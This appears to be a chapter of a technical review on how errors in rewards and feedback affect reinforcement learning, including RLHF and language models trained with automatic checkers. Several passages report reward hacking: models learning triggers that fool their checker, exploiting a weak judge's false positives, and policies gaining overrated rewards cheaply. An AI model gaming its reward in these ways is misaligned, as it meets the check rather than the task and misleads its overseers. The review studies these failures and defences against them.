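The first bracket is small if the predictor doesn't underrate one particular option, but keeping the last term small requires that the predictor not overrate any option.

An average error also depends on what the average is taken over. Let *D(s,a)* be the share of the training data that shows action *a* in state *s*, and let *e* be the average absolute error on those data. A policy π spends its (discounted) time differently, with a share $d_\pi(s,a)$ on each pair. If $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio $d_\pi(s,a)/D(s,a)$, then

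$$|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le \frac{C_\pi\, e}{1-\gamma}$$

This ratio measures *coverage* and is low for policies whose behaviour is common in the data. In the example, the agent spends all its time on a behaviour that makes up a thousandth of the data, so $C_\pi$ is 1,000, $C_\pi e$ is 1, and the bound is useless. With rewards between 0 and 1, a predictor with an average error of *e* can completely misjudge any behaviour whose share of the data is below *e*. To rule this out, a designer would have to get the average error well below the data share of the rarest behaviour the agent could adopt, and for a language model that share is effectively zero.

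Training moves the agent towards high scores and away from the behaviour in the data. This change is called *distribution shift*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore calls for a reward model that stays reliable on the outputs that optimisation will lead to, as well as on existing labels. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where reliability fell during training. A weak judge marked a language model against a list of medical criteria, and of the criteria it newly credited, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%.

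Perfect demonstrations can make poor training data for the same reason. If every recording shows Mario clearing the pit, the data include no trainer's reaction to a fall, so the estimator's score for walking off the edge is a guess.

### The highest of many noisy estimates

Selection can cause trouble even when the predictor doesn't badly misjudge any single behaviour. Suppose 100 options are all worth 0.5, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent takes the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of 100 normal errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations. The chosen option's estimate is therefore about 0.75 on average, though the option is worth only 0.5. The expected excess is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 options and about 3.2 with 1,000, and it keeps growing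 slowly as options are added. Decision analysts call this overestimation the *optimizer's curse*.

Here the agent is only disappointed, because all the options are equally good. It loses true reward when it knows some options better than others. Add an option that is worth 0.7 and that the predictor scores exactly right. At least one of the 100 inferior options will beat it with a probability of

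$$1 - \Phi(2)^{100} \approx 1 - 0.977^{100} \approx 0.90$$

where Φ(2) is the chance that a normal error stays below two standard deviations. So nine times out of ten the agent passes over the best option and loses 0.2. If the standard deviation were 0.05 instead of 0.1, this would happen about three times in a thousand.

Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks usually resemble the bad case. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and few of them appear in the data, so some will almost certainly be overrated. This argument concerns typical tasks and is not a theorem. The calculation above assumes independent errors, but a neural network tends to make similar errors on similar behaviours. This reduces the effective number of independent draws. However, when one behaviour is overrated, similar behaviours usually are too, which makes it easier for gradual learning to find.

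### A few corrupted states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, examined how badly an agent can do when the reward it observes is wrong in some states. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and a *corruption function* maps the true reward to the observed one. In one of their examples, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1 although the true reward is 0. They considered assuming that observed rewards are never off by more than ε, but decided against it because all their examples violate that assumption.

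Without any restriction on the corruption, no agent can do well in general. For every environment there is another in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and a different corruption function produces the same observations. The agent can't distinguish the two, so it acts the same way in both, and its true rewards in them add up to 1 on every step. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. The robot might avoid the shower and bake cakes, for example, but it can't tell whether the cake reward is the corrupt one.

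Their other negative result assumes a much easier task, in which the agent can reach every state and stay there, high rewards are plentiful, and only a few states are corrupt. Two corrupt states are enough to cause failure if the state that looks best is actually the worst and one that looks poor is actually the best. With 1,000 states that might be corrupt, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose 0.999 per step out of a possible 1. A Bayesian agent that knows about corruption and treats the observed reward only as evidence can lose just as much, because nothing it observes distinguishes this environment from one in which the attractive state is as good as it looks.

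These are worst cases over a class of environments. Two wrong predictions in a thousand will often be harmless, for example if they make mediocre states look slightly better. The theorem rules out any guarantee based only on the number of errors.

Everitt and colleagues propose *quantilisation* as a partial defence. Instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random among all states above a threshold. If *q* of the |*S*| states are corrupt, the best threshold is $1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, and the average regret per step is at most

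$$1-\Big(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\Big)^2$$

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97. At least 31 states lie above it, at most one of them is corrupt, and the regret is at most about 0.06. The method requires that good states far outnumber corrupt ones and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues call their version for other tasks unsuitable for practical use. Ordinary randomness in choosing actions doesn't give the same protection. If 99 actions out of 100 lead to the shower, an agent that sometimes acts at random mostly ends up there.

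### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

A more common defence is the KL penalty. It measures how far the agent has moved from its starting policy by the *KL divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and *x* an output. It is 0 when the policies are identical, and it grows when π often produces things that $\pi_0$ almost never would. The agent maximises the average predicted reward minus λ times this divergence. For a one-step task the solution is known: $\pi(x)$ is proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{\hat r(x)/\lambda}$.

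*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a case with three outputs. The starting policy produces the outputs A and B 49% of the time each and C only 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The predicted reward is 60% true value and 40% a spurious score for some irrelevant feature. Suppose that only C has the feature, with a score of 1. The predictions are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Over the starting policy's outputs, prediction and truth have a correlation of 0.82, so the predictor looks useful. Weakening the penalty gives the following results:

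| Penalty weight λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean predicted reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The predicted reward rises throughout, but the true value rises only while the agent is replacing B with A, then falls below its starting level as the agent shifts to C. A penalty of the right strength helps here, but finding that strength requires the true values, or at least some fresh evaluations.

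In other cases, no penalty is strong enough to give protection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the predicted reward as the true utility plus an error, and examine how often the starting policy's outputs have extreme errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. They prove that if the predicted reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high predicted reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

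A policy can raise its average predicted reward while barely diverging from the starting policy if it produces extremely overrated outputs very rarely. Suppose the chance of a predicted reward above *t* is $1/t^3$, so that one in a billion of the starting policy's outputs scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains about 15 in average predicted reward, at a divergence of about 0.15. If it instead uses outputs that score above a million, it needs to produce them only once in 100,000 outputs for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, both policies would gain about 10 at a divergence of about 10, so using more extreme outputs wouldn't reduce the divergence needed for a given gain. If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence has almost the same average utility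 as the starting policy, so the agent can have an enormous predicted reward and a negligible penalty without being any better than before training.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together. A predictor with a limited range, such as a decoder that outputs a probability, can't have heavy tails in the strict sense. They also tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. When they searched for token sequences that one model scored too highly, the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 for a gain of about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

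Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the utility has no upper limit, then the average true utility grows without limit as the penalty weight goes to zero. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and they expect it to fail in practice. Without it, an unbiased predictor is not enough. In their counterexample, the true utility follows a standard normal distribution. The predictor is exact for behaviours with utilities beyond ±1, but makes normally distributed errors with mean 0 and variance 4 for the rest. Almost all behaviours with a predicted score above 6 then have a true utility between −1 and 1 and a large positive error, because true utilities above 6 are about a million times rarer. They state that the average utility of the top scorers tends to 0 as the threshold rises. By direct calculation it tends to 1, but either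 way it does not grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues suspect that similar dependence explains why experiments have measured falling true reward even with reward models that seem light-tailed.

### Pessimism where the predictor is uncertain

*Pessimism* means scoring each option by a low estimate of its value instead of the best estimate. Suppose the predictor comes with an honest margin *u(x)*, so that the true value is always within *u(x)* of the prediction, and let the agent choose the option $\hat x$ with the highest $\hat f(x) - u(x)$. Then

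$$f(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat f(\hat x) - u(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat f(x^*) - u(x^*) \;\ge\; f(x^*) - 2u(x^*)$$

The agent loses at most twice the margin of the best option. Options that the predictor has no information about have wide margins, so the agent avoids them. In the earlier example, subtracting three standard deviations from the predicted score of each uncertain option would lower the typical top score among them from 0.75 to 0.45, and the agent would almost always choose the option worth 0.7.

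With pessimism, the data need only be informative about one good policy, rather than about every policy that the agent might wrongly prefer. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example in which all but one of the recorded comparisons are between the same two actions. As people repeat that comparison, a pessimistic agent's loss shrinks to zero, but the average loss of an agent that trusts the fitted reward stays above 0.1.

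Buckman and colleagues found roughly the predicted pattern in a grid world and four small video games. Agents that took their estimates at face value did well on data from random behaviour and badly on data from a near-optimal policy. Pessimistic agents coped with both, except in the game Freeway, where the pessimistic agent barely improved on the policy that had collected the data. The agent that took its estimates at face value played Freeway almost perfectly at intermediate levels of randomness. Pessimism can hurt performance in this way because an agent that avoids everything uncertain also avoids some good options.

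*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) criticises the standard methods for language models for treating the estimated reward as if it were exact. A more cautious method would subtract a margin for error, but in 2020 Buckman and colleagues saw no way to compute a useful one for neural networks. A common substitute is to train several reward models and lower the score where they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) instead proposes a single model that predicts a distribution of rewards. Neither approach is sure to detect an error in the training data. For example, if a face decoder labelled laughter as approval in every recording, and people laughed when Mario ran into the wall, all the reward models would score running into the wall highly.

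Buckman and colleagues also show that a penalty on policy change is a crude form of pessimism. It amounts to assuming maximum uncertainty about every departure from the behaviour in the data, however much evidence there is. Their version of the penalty, which measures distance differently from the KL divergence, may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data. At γ = 0.99, a penalty at 1% of full strength is enough to make the agent simply imitate the behaviour in the data.

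### Fresh feedback on new behaviour

People can also evaluate what the agent does now. In the example with 1,000 behaviours, one honest rating of the behaviour the agent chooses is enough to show that it is bad, whereas 100 ratings of random behaviours would probably not include it. A TAMER agent gets ratings of its current behaviour only while the trainer is present.

Correcting one overrated behaviour may only lead the agent to the next. If thirty bad behaviours score above the best good one, the agent can need thirty rounds of correction, and a language model can vary a bad answer almost endlessly. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey, a language model could learn to produce a trigger that made its checker err. When training would otherwise have stalled, using a trusted checker on every tenth step prevented the stall, though learning was still slower. When training would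 have collapsed, the trusted checker was needed on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. In another study, where a model trained on its own majority answers, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse only if the researchers targeted the problems rather than choosing them at random.

Collecting more feedback through the same faulty decoder repeats the error. Everitt and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one, for example from a person who reviews a recording in the laboratory. If feedback is corrupted in at most *q* states, the agent can recover the true reward of any state it can learn about from more than 2*q* states, because most of the reports will be correct. This works when a sensor fails only in certain states, such as in the shower, but not when the reviewer misjudges the behaviour itself,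 because then all the reports are wrong in the same way.

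## Simulations that add errors to a known reward

An experimenter who knows the true reward can measure exactly how much prediction errors worsen the learned policy. The experimenter corrupts the reward by a chosen rule, trains the agent only on the corrupted version, and then scores the policy on the true one. Wang and colleagues used this design in CartPole, where agents trained on flipped rewards learned to let the pole fall early.

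The corruption rule simulates a careless trainer or a poor decoder. It specifies the error rate, whether errors are new at every step or fixed throughout training, and whether they affect all behaviour equally or mostly one kind. At the same error rate, the other two choices can determine whether the agent learns.

### Flipping a scripted teacher's feedback

Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, simulated a trainer with two keys. Their trainer is a program that contains an expert policy. At regular intervals, such as every ten steps, it compares the agent's action with the expert's and gives +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The experimenters then flipped each evaluation with a fixed probability of up to 40%. The learner, Deep COACH, has no reward estimator. It changes the parameters θ of the policy directly, in proportion to the feedback *f*:

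$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

A +1 makes the action more probable in that state, and a −1 makes it less probable.

The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft in Lunar Lander, and, in Door Key, finding a key and unlocking a door to reach a goal. With unlimited feedback, the pole-balancing agent still learned at a 40% error rate, though slowly. With a limit of 1,000 evaluations, enough to learn a nearly perfect policy from error-free feedback, its performance fell as training went on. In Door Key, at the same error rate, the agent's return was about 0.2 with the limit and up to 0.4 without it.

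The result with unlimited feedback fits the theory of random errors. At 40% flips, *J* is 0.2, so the agent needs roughly $1/J^2 = 25$ times as much feedback, and 1,000 evaluations are worth about 40 clean ones. The decline during training probably has another cause. Deep COACH stores its feedback and trains on it repeatedly, so once the limit is reached, it keeps reinforcing the same wrong evaluations, which now act as fixed errors.

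### A predictor as a filter

To deal with this, Li, Das and Taylor added a classifier that predicts the teacher's feedback from the state and the action. The classifier could serve as a reward estimator, but the agent never receives its predictions as reward. The algorithm uses them only to decide which of the teacher's evaluations to treat as correct.

The algorithm first trains the classifier on a small set of clean feedback. During the agent's training, it repeatedly draws a batch of stored evaluations and computes the classifier's loss on each one, $-\log P(f \mid s,a)$. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that firing the main engine just above the ground deserves "good". If the teacher's recorded evaluation is "good", the loss is about 0.1. If it is "bad", the loss is about 2.3, which suggests the evaluation may be wrong. With an error rate of 30%, the algorithm keeps the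 70% of the batch with the lowest losses. It reverses the evaluations with the highest losses, since there are only two categories and reversing a wrong label corrects it. Both the policy and the classifier then train on the cleaned batch.

In the pole task with 30% errors, continuing to update the classifier on data it had just filtered raised the share of correct feedback to about 95%, although such updates could have entrenched its mistakes. A classifier trained on 25 clean examples and then frozen left the share at around 70%, no better than no filter, because the agent soon reached states unlike those in the examples.

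The full method learned all three tasks at 30% errors. At 40%, it was unstable in the pole task and scored below the 200 points that count as a successful landing in Lunar Lander, though it still beat Deep COACH given the same amount of clean feedback. In Lunar Lander, a version that dropped suspicious evaluations instead of reversing them failed. The filter also helped Deep TAMER. With unlimited feedback, plain Deep COACH eventually performed nearly as well, so the filter only made learning faster.

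The filter needs the error rate and some clean feedback (about 20 to 40 examples in the pole task and 150 in Lunar Lander), which a designer may not have. When the initial examples also contained errors, the method handled error rates of 10% and 20% but began to degrade at 30%. It also relies on errors being irregular. If a teacher always punished the same good action, the classifier would learn that mistake as easily as any correct rule and come to predict it with confidence.

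### Fitting and repeating noisy rankings

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, used language models in place of human judges. A model read descriptions of two successive states in a grid world and ranked them by progress towards the goal. The researchers then fitted a score σ(*s*) to the rankings with the Bradley-Terry model. Because they knew the correct rankings, they could check both the language model and the fitted score on 1,000 pairs from each task. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the language model's rankings, then that of the fitted score.

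| Language model | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% → 77% | 54% → 55% | 58% → 66% |
| Mixtral | 76% → 89% | 65% → 74% | 60% → 66% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% → 98% | 89% → 97% | 90% → 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 98% → 98% | 99% → 99% |

The fitted score was often more accurate than the rankings it came from, and never less accurate. A smooth function of the state can't easily reproduce scattered mistakes, so it fits what similar pairs have in common. The improvement depends on the rankings containing some signal. With one locked door, Llama-3 8B's rankings were barely better than chance, and fitting raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

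Lin and colleagues then rewarded the agent for the change in score,

$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

instead of for the score itself. Around any closed loop these rewards add up to zero, whatever errors σ contains, so without discounting an agent gains nothing by circling. The zero point of the score also cancels. The agents still needed a small penalty per step or a discount to finish promptly, but their performance depended much less on its size than when the score served as the reward.

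Asking for each ranking several times adds information about confidence. If a share *c* of the answers ranks state *a* above state *b*, the Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is lowest when

$$\sigma(s_a) - \sigma(s_b) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The gap is 2.2 at 90% agreement, 0.4 at 60%, and zero at 50%. Pairs that the language model ranks inconsistently therefore produce almost no reward, whether the ranking is right or wrong.

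The researchers added random errors to correct rankings for the task with two locked doors, reducing accuracy to between 60% and 90%, and simulated up to ten queries per pair. At 60% accuracy, agents trained on single queries received no reward, while those trained on ten queries per pair came close to the best possible return. The binomial distribution explains the gain. If ten independent answers are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 63% of the time, wrong 17% of the time and tied otherwise. Among pairs without a tie, the majority is right 79% of the time, and the fitted score then generalises across pairs.

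The simulated answers were independent by construction, whereas a real judge asked ten times may make the same mistake each time. Querying Mixtral five times did speed up learning in the tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it, so its errors were at least partly independent. Using several different judges does not fully solve the problem either. Gupta and Joshi cite Kohli's analysis, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine leading language models made such similar errors that they were equivalent to about two independent judges.

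### Errors modelled on human raters

Human raters use scales unevenly, and their errors aren't purely random. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) distorted an automatic translation score to imitate ratings that are coarse, variable or harsh. They reported that their algorithm was robust to all three distortions.

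Variable ratings add noise, which averages out if the mean rating equals the true score. Coarse ratings erase small differences. For example, on a scale with the levels 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, translations worth 0.65 and 0.85 both receive 0.75. Harsh ratings can change which policy scores highest. Suppose a harsh rater squares every true score. A better translation still gets a higher rating, but a policy that always scores 0.6 now averages 0.36, while one that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise averages 0.5. The agent therefore learns the second policy, although the first has the higher true average.

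In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, mostly simulated robots that learn to move. The kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions. A description gives the average reward of a cluster of similar situations and actions. To keep the kinds comparable, the researchers generally added errors to the underlying rewards and derived the feedback from the result. Comparisons were therefore most likely to be wrong when the two behaviours were almost equally good. This is more realistic than flipping labels at random, and it does less harm because mistakes between nearly equal behaviours matter little.

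As noise increased, reward models fitted to ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward. Those fitted to descriptions declined less, as did the performance of agents trained on them. Averaging over clusters probably explains this, but people would find such descriptions hard to give. For corrections, moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise kept the model from overweighting tiny differences.

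They also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of an agent's performance. With the four-legged Ant, the correlation was high but the agents were mediocre, while some Humanoid agents came close to expert performance on rewards that correlated poorly with the true ones. The researchers measured the correlation on recorded behaviour, but an agent soon starts to behave differently as it trains.

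None of these simulations includes errors that depend on a specific feature of the behaviour. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied such errors in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. According to Gupta and Joshi, in some settings a leading noise-robust method got much worse, and a method with no special protection often did better.

### What a scripted teacher leaves out

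A human trainer's errors are correlated. Someone who thinks Mario should never sprint towards a pit will punish every running jump, including the necessary ones. The agent can't average out this error by jumping more often, and a filter for irregular evaluations won't detect it.

Human error rates also change over time. In the museum experiment with Mario, people gave much less feedback as the session went on, and their attention may have declined too. CANDERE-COACH assumes a constant error rate. If that rate is set to 30% and the trainer gets only 10% of evaluations wrong, the filter will still treat 30 in every 100 as unreliable, at least 20 of them correct. If the trainer later tires and gets 50% wrong, at least 20 wrong evaluations in every 100 will pass the filter.

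People's feedback on an action depends on what the agent has done before. A trainer may cheer the first time Mario clears a pit and ignore the fiftieth. Deep COACH can in principle account for this, because it treats feedback as a judgement relative to the agent's usual behaviour. The experiment didn't test this ability, because the scripted teacher always judges the same action the same way. The scripted teacher also doesn't laugh when Mario runs into a wall, as a person might. If errors are independent of behaviour, the agent can't learn to cause them, so experiments with random flips can't measure how often exploitable errors arise. Li, Das and Taylor left experiments with people and with feature-dependent errors for later work.

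### Language models with a corrupted checker

Experimenters can flip rewards in the same way when a language model trains on problems with an automatic checker, which compares the answer with a key or runs tests on a program. These experiments involve no human feedback, but the model learns from the rewards as it would from predicted approval.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reversed the marks for a share of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 4.82% to 75.85% with clean marks, and to 72.02% with the marks reversed on 40% of the questions. The model therefore kept about 95% of the improvement at a *J* of only 0.2. It didn't learn when half the marks were reversed, which makes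 *J* 0.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under the same treatment when the rewards were flipped on 30% of the questions. *J* was 0.4, twice the value at which Qwen had done well, and the theory of random errors predicts only slower learning at that value. That prediction depends on the model producing enough good answers for training to amplify. Llama may have produced too few, but the scores alone can't establish the cause.

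Rad and colleagues flipped the marks for individual answers to Python problems and confirmed on new problems that learning reverses when *J* falls below 0. But errors reduced the gains even when *J* was positive. Training without added errors raised the score of their model, Qwen2.5-3B, from about 13% to 20.8%. At *J* = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. Within two passes over the data, the noisy runs made at most about two fifths of the clean run's progress.

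The two experiments differ in model, task and amount of training, so their scores don't show how much a given error rate affects performance in general. They also differ in whether errors affect all answers to a question or individual answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested that difference directly in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*.

### Errors that come in groups

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and evaluated them on 90 others with the correct tests. The reward was the share of tests passed. At an error rate of 10%, they flipped either single test results or all the results for one answer. In other runs, they flipped one test for every answer in the group, or everything in the group at once. The final scores of Qwen3 8B, which started at 0.487, were:

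| What a single error flips | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean tests) | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group of answers | 0.883 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 |
| All results for one answer | 0.863 |
| One test for one answer | 0.852 |

Errors that covered the whole group did almost no damage. GRPO compares the answers in a group with one another, so reversing every mark reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

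$$(1-p)\,A + p\,(-A) = (1-2p)\,A$$

and at *p* = 0.1 the model keeps 80% of the signal.

Errors in individual marks also distort the comparison within the group. Suppose 90% of answers are correct and the marks are pass or fail. The clean marks have a standard deviation of 0.3, so a correct answer's average advantage exceeds a wrong one's by 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. Flipping each mark independently with 10% probability shrinks the average difference in reward to 0.8 and raises the standard deviation to 0.38, so the gap in advantage falls to 2.1, or 63% of its clean value. When all eight answers in a group are correct, there is a 57% chance that at least one is marked wrong, and GRPO then gives a correct answer a negative advantage. Flipping the whole group does less harm in this case, because the eight marks stay equal and the model learns nothing from them.

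As Plesner and colleagues raised the rate of whole-group errors, the average loss stayed below one point up to 20%, reached about two points at 30%, and became substantial from 40%. The title of their paper is stronger than the evidence supports. At 20% errors, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and they write that their estimates don't establish a general tolerance threshold. They also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no problem had a permanently wrong test. The comparison of error types rests on one or two runs for most settings, although results with another model, GLM4 9B, were broadly similar. A small penalty for answers without a proper code block was never corrupted, so even the noisiest runs had some reliable reward.

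Their design can't settle whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. Suppose that one coin toss turns all passes in a group into fails with probability *a*, and another turns all fails into passes with probability *b*. If both happen, the advantages reverse. If only one happens, all marks become equal and the signal disappears. The average advantage is therefore

$$\big[(1-a)(1-b) - ab\big]A = (1-a-b)\,A = J\,A$$

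and exchanging *a* and *b* changes neither this average nor any of the probabilities behind it.

Real checkers seem to lie between the two extremes. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on different answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it. They also report that, on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones (*J* = 0.90), while a language model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones (*J* = 0.50). Judged by error rate alone, both are well within the range where training still worked in experiments with random flips.

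The error rate alone is a poor guide to how well training will go, however. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the trained model finished at 0.869, close to the clean result. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges correctly predicted more than 90% of the passes, but the smaller one mistook more failures for passes. The pattern is consistent with the trained model learning to exploit those mistakes, but one run per judge isn't enough to prove it.

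### When wrong answers get systematic rewards

In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang put the model's own wrong answers into the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of it was. The trained models were also less likely than the untrained one to find a correct answer in several attempts.

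A random flip sometimes rewards a wrong answer, but not the same one each time. An answer key that contains the model's most common mistake rewards that mistake whenever the model repeats it, and gives nothing for the right answer. The standard correction for error rates failed here even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rates, because the errors depend on the question. A human trainer who believes the same wrong answer would give similar feedback. The run with nominally 100% errors still contained some good feedback, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct.

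Exploitable false positives can do much more damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues built checkers that wrongly accepted any answer with a particular feature (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026). According to Gupta and Joshi, one such error reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another held it at 64.3%. The damage depended on the product of how often the model produced the feature before training and how much extra reward the feature earned. The model didn't exploit a checker that accepted the feature only half the time, because the extra reward was too small.

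Some systematic errors are nearly harmless. In one experiment, incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on other problems. The number of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow, because the tests' errors gave the model no general trick to learn.

These differences account for most of the conflict between "good enough" and "destructive". Gupta and Joshi conclude that one claim concerns random flips and the other concerns wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. This explanation is convincing because each kind of error has its own mechanism, but it leaves some results unexplained, above all Llama's collapse under random flips. El Mansouri and colleagues also found that random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They had trained for a fixed time, with a KL penalty but without *clipping*,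 the usual limit on how far a single update can change the model. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave language models rewards unrelated to their answers. *J* is 0 in this case, so the models should learn nothing. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little or got worse. Most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release.

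Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. Even with random rewards, the limit on updates can favour what the model already tends to do, and this Qwen model tends to reason by writing code, which suits the problems. Wu and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2026) instead suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Chen and colleagues (*Exploration vs. Exploitation*, 2026) calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and they find gains in some other strong models too. The three studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, and nobody has settled what causes the effect.

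The dispute matters for experiments with added errors because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. If random rewards can produce most of the improvement, a high score after training on noisy rewards doesn't show that the model learned from the correct ones. A run on uninformative rewards can test this. Lv and colleagues' run with 50% flips is such a test, and the model didn't learn, so its 72% score with 40% flips probably reflects learning from the correct rewards. Their Llama result shows, however, that other models don't necessarily tolerate 40% flips.

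## A replay study of game agents trained on feedback predicted from faces

In the museum study of Infinite Mario, Li and colleagues filmed visitors training Mario with the two keys. They then fitted a decoder to predict, from the visitors' faces in the video, which key a trainer pressed, and trained new agents on its predictions. Unlike the errors in the simulations, which the experimenters chose, the tens of thousands of errors in this study came from the decoder.

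### Four groups of trainers

The visitors, aged 6 to 72, came in groups of up to four, typically families or friends. Each visitor trained a separate Mario at a separate table, with a camera on the screen. The researchers excluded 63 of the 561 participants, leaving 498. Most of the exclusions were for misunderstanding the instructions, pressing keys at random or interrupting relatives.

The researchers told some trainers that happy and sad faces would count as reward alongside the keys. In fact, only the keys trained the agent, because reading faces reliably in real time in a museum was too difficult. The researchers also showed some trainers a leaderboard with the names, scores and ranks of everyone in their group. Trainers were randomly assigned to get the instruction, the leaderboard, both or neither.

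Both changes made faces move more. Software tracked 512 points on each face, and the researchers measured how much the points moved within a second of each keypress. The instruction mainly increased movement around the mouth, while the leaderboard increased it over almost the whole face.

### The decoder and its accuracy

For each keypress, the decoder received a two-second clip that started one second before the press. Most expressions of felt emotion last between half a second and four seconds, and the groups differed most clearly at this length. Software warped every frame onto an average face seen from the front, so that the eyes and mouth stayed in the same place. This probably also removed most nodding and shaking of the head. A convolutional network, which detects visual patterns, summarised each frame. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence in order, combined the summaries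 and output "good" or "bad".

The researchers divided the trainers into five sets, fitted the decoder on four and tested it on the fifth, then rotated the sets. In each rotation, no trainer appeared in both the training and test data. Otherwise the decoder could have learned the habits of individual trainers, which would not help with a new user. The data contained 107,395 positive and 99,702 negative keypresses.

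| Group | Trainers | Accuracy on positive keypresses | Accuracy on negative keypresses | Overall | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 62% | 69% | 66% | 0.31 |
| Told that faces count | 100 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 0.38 |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 75% | 70% | 73% | 0.45 |
| Both | 154 | 79% | 75% | 78% | 0.54 |

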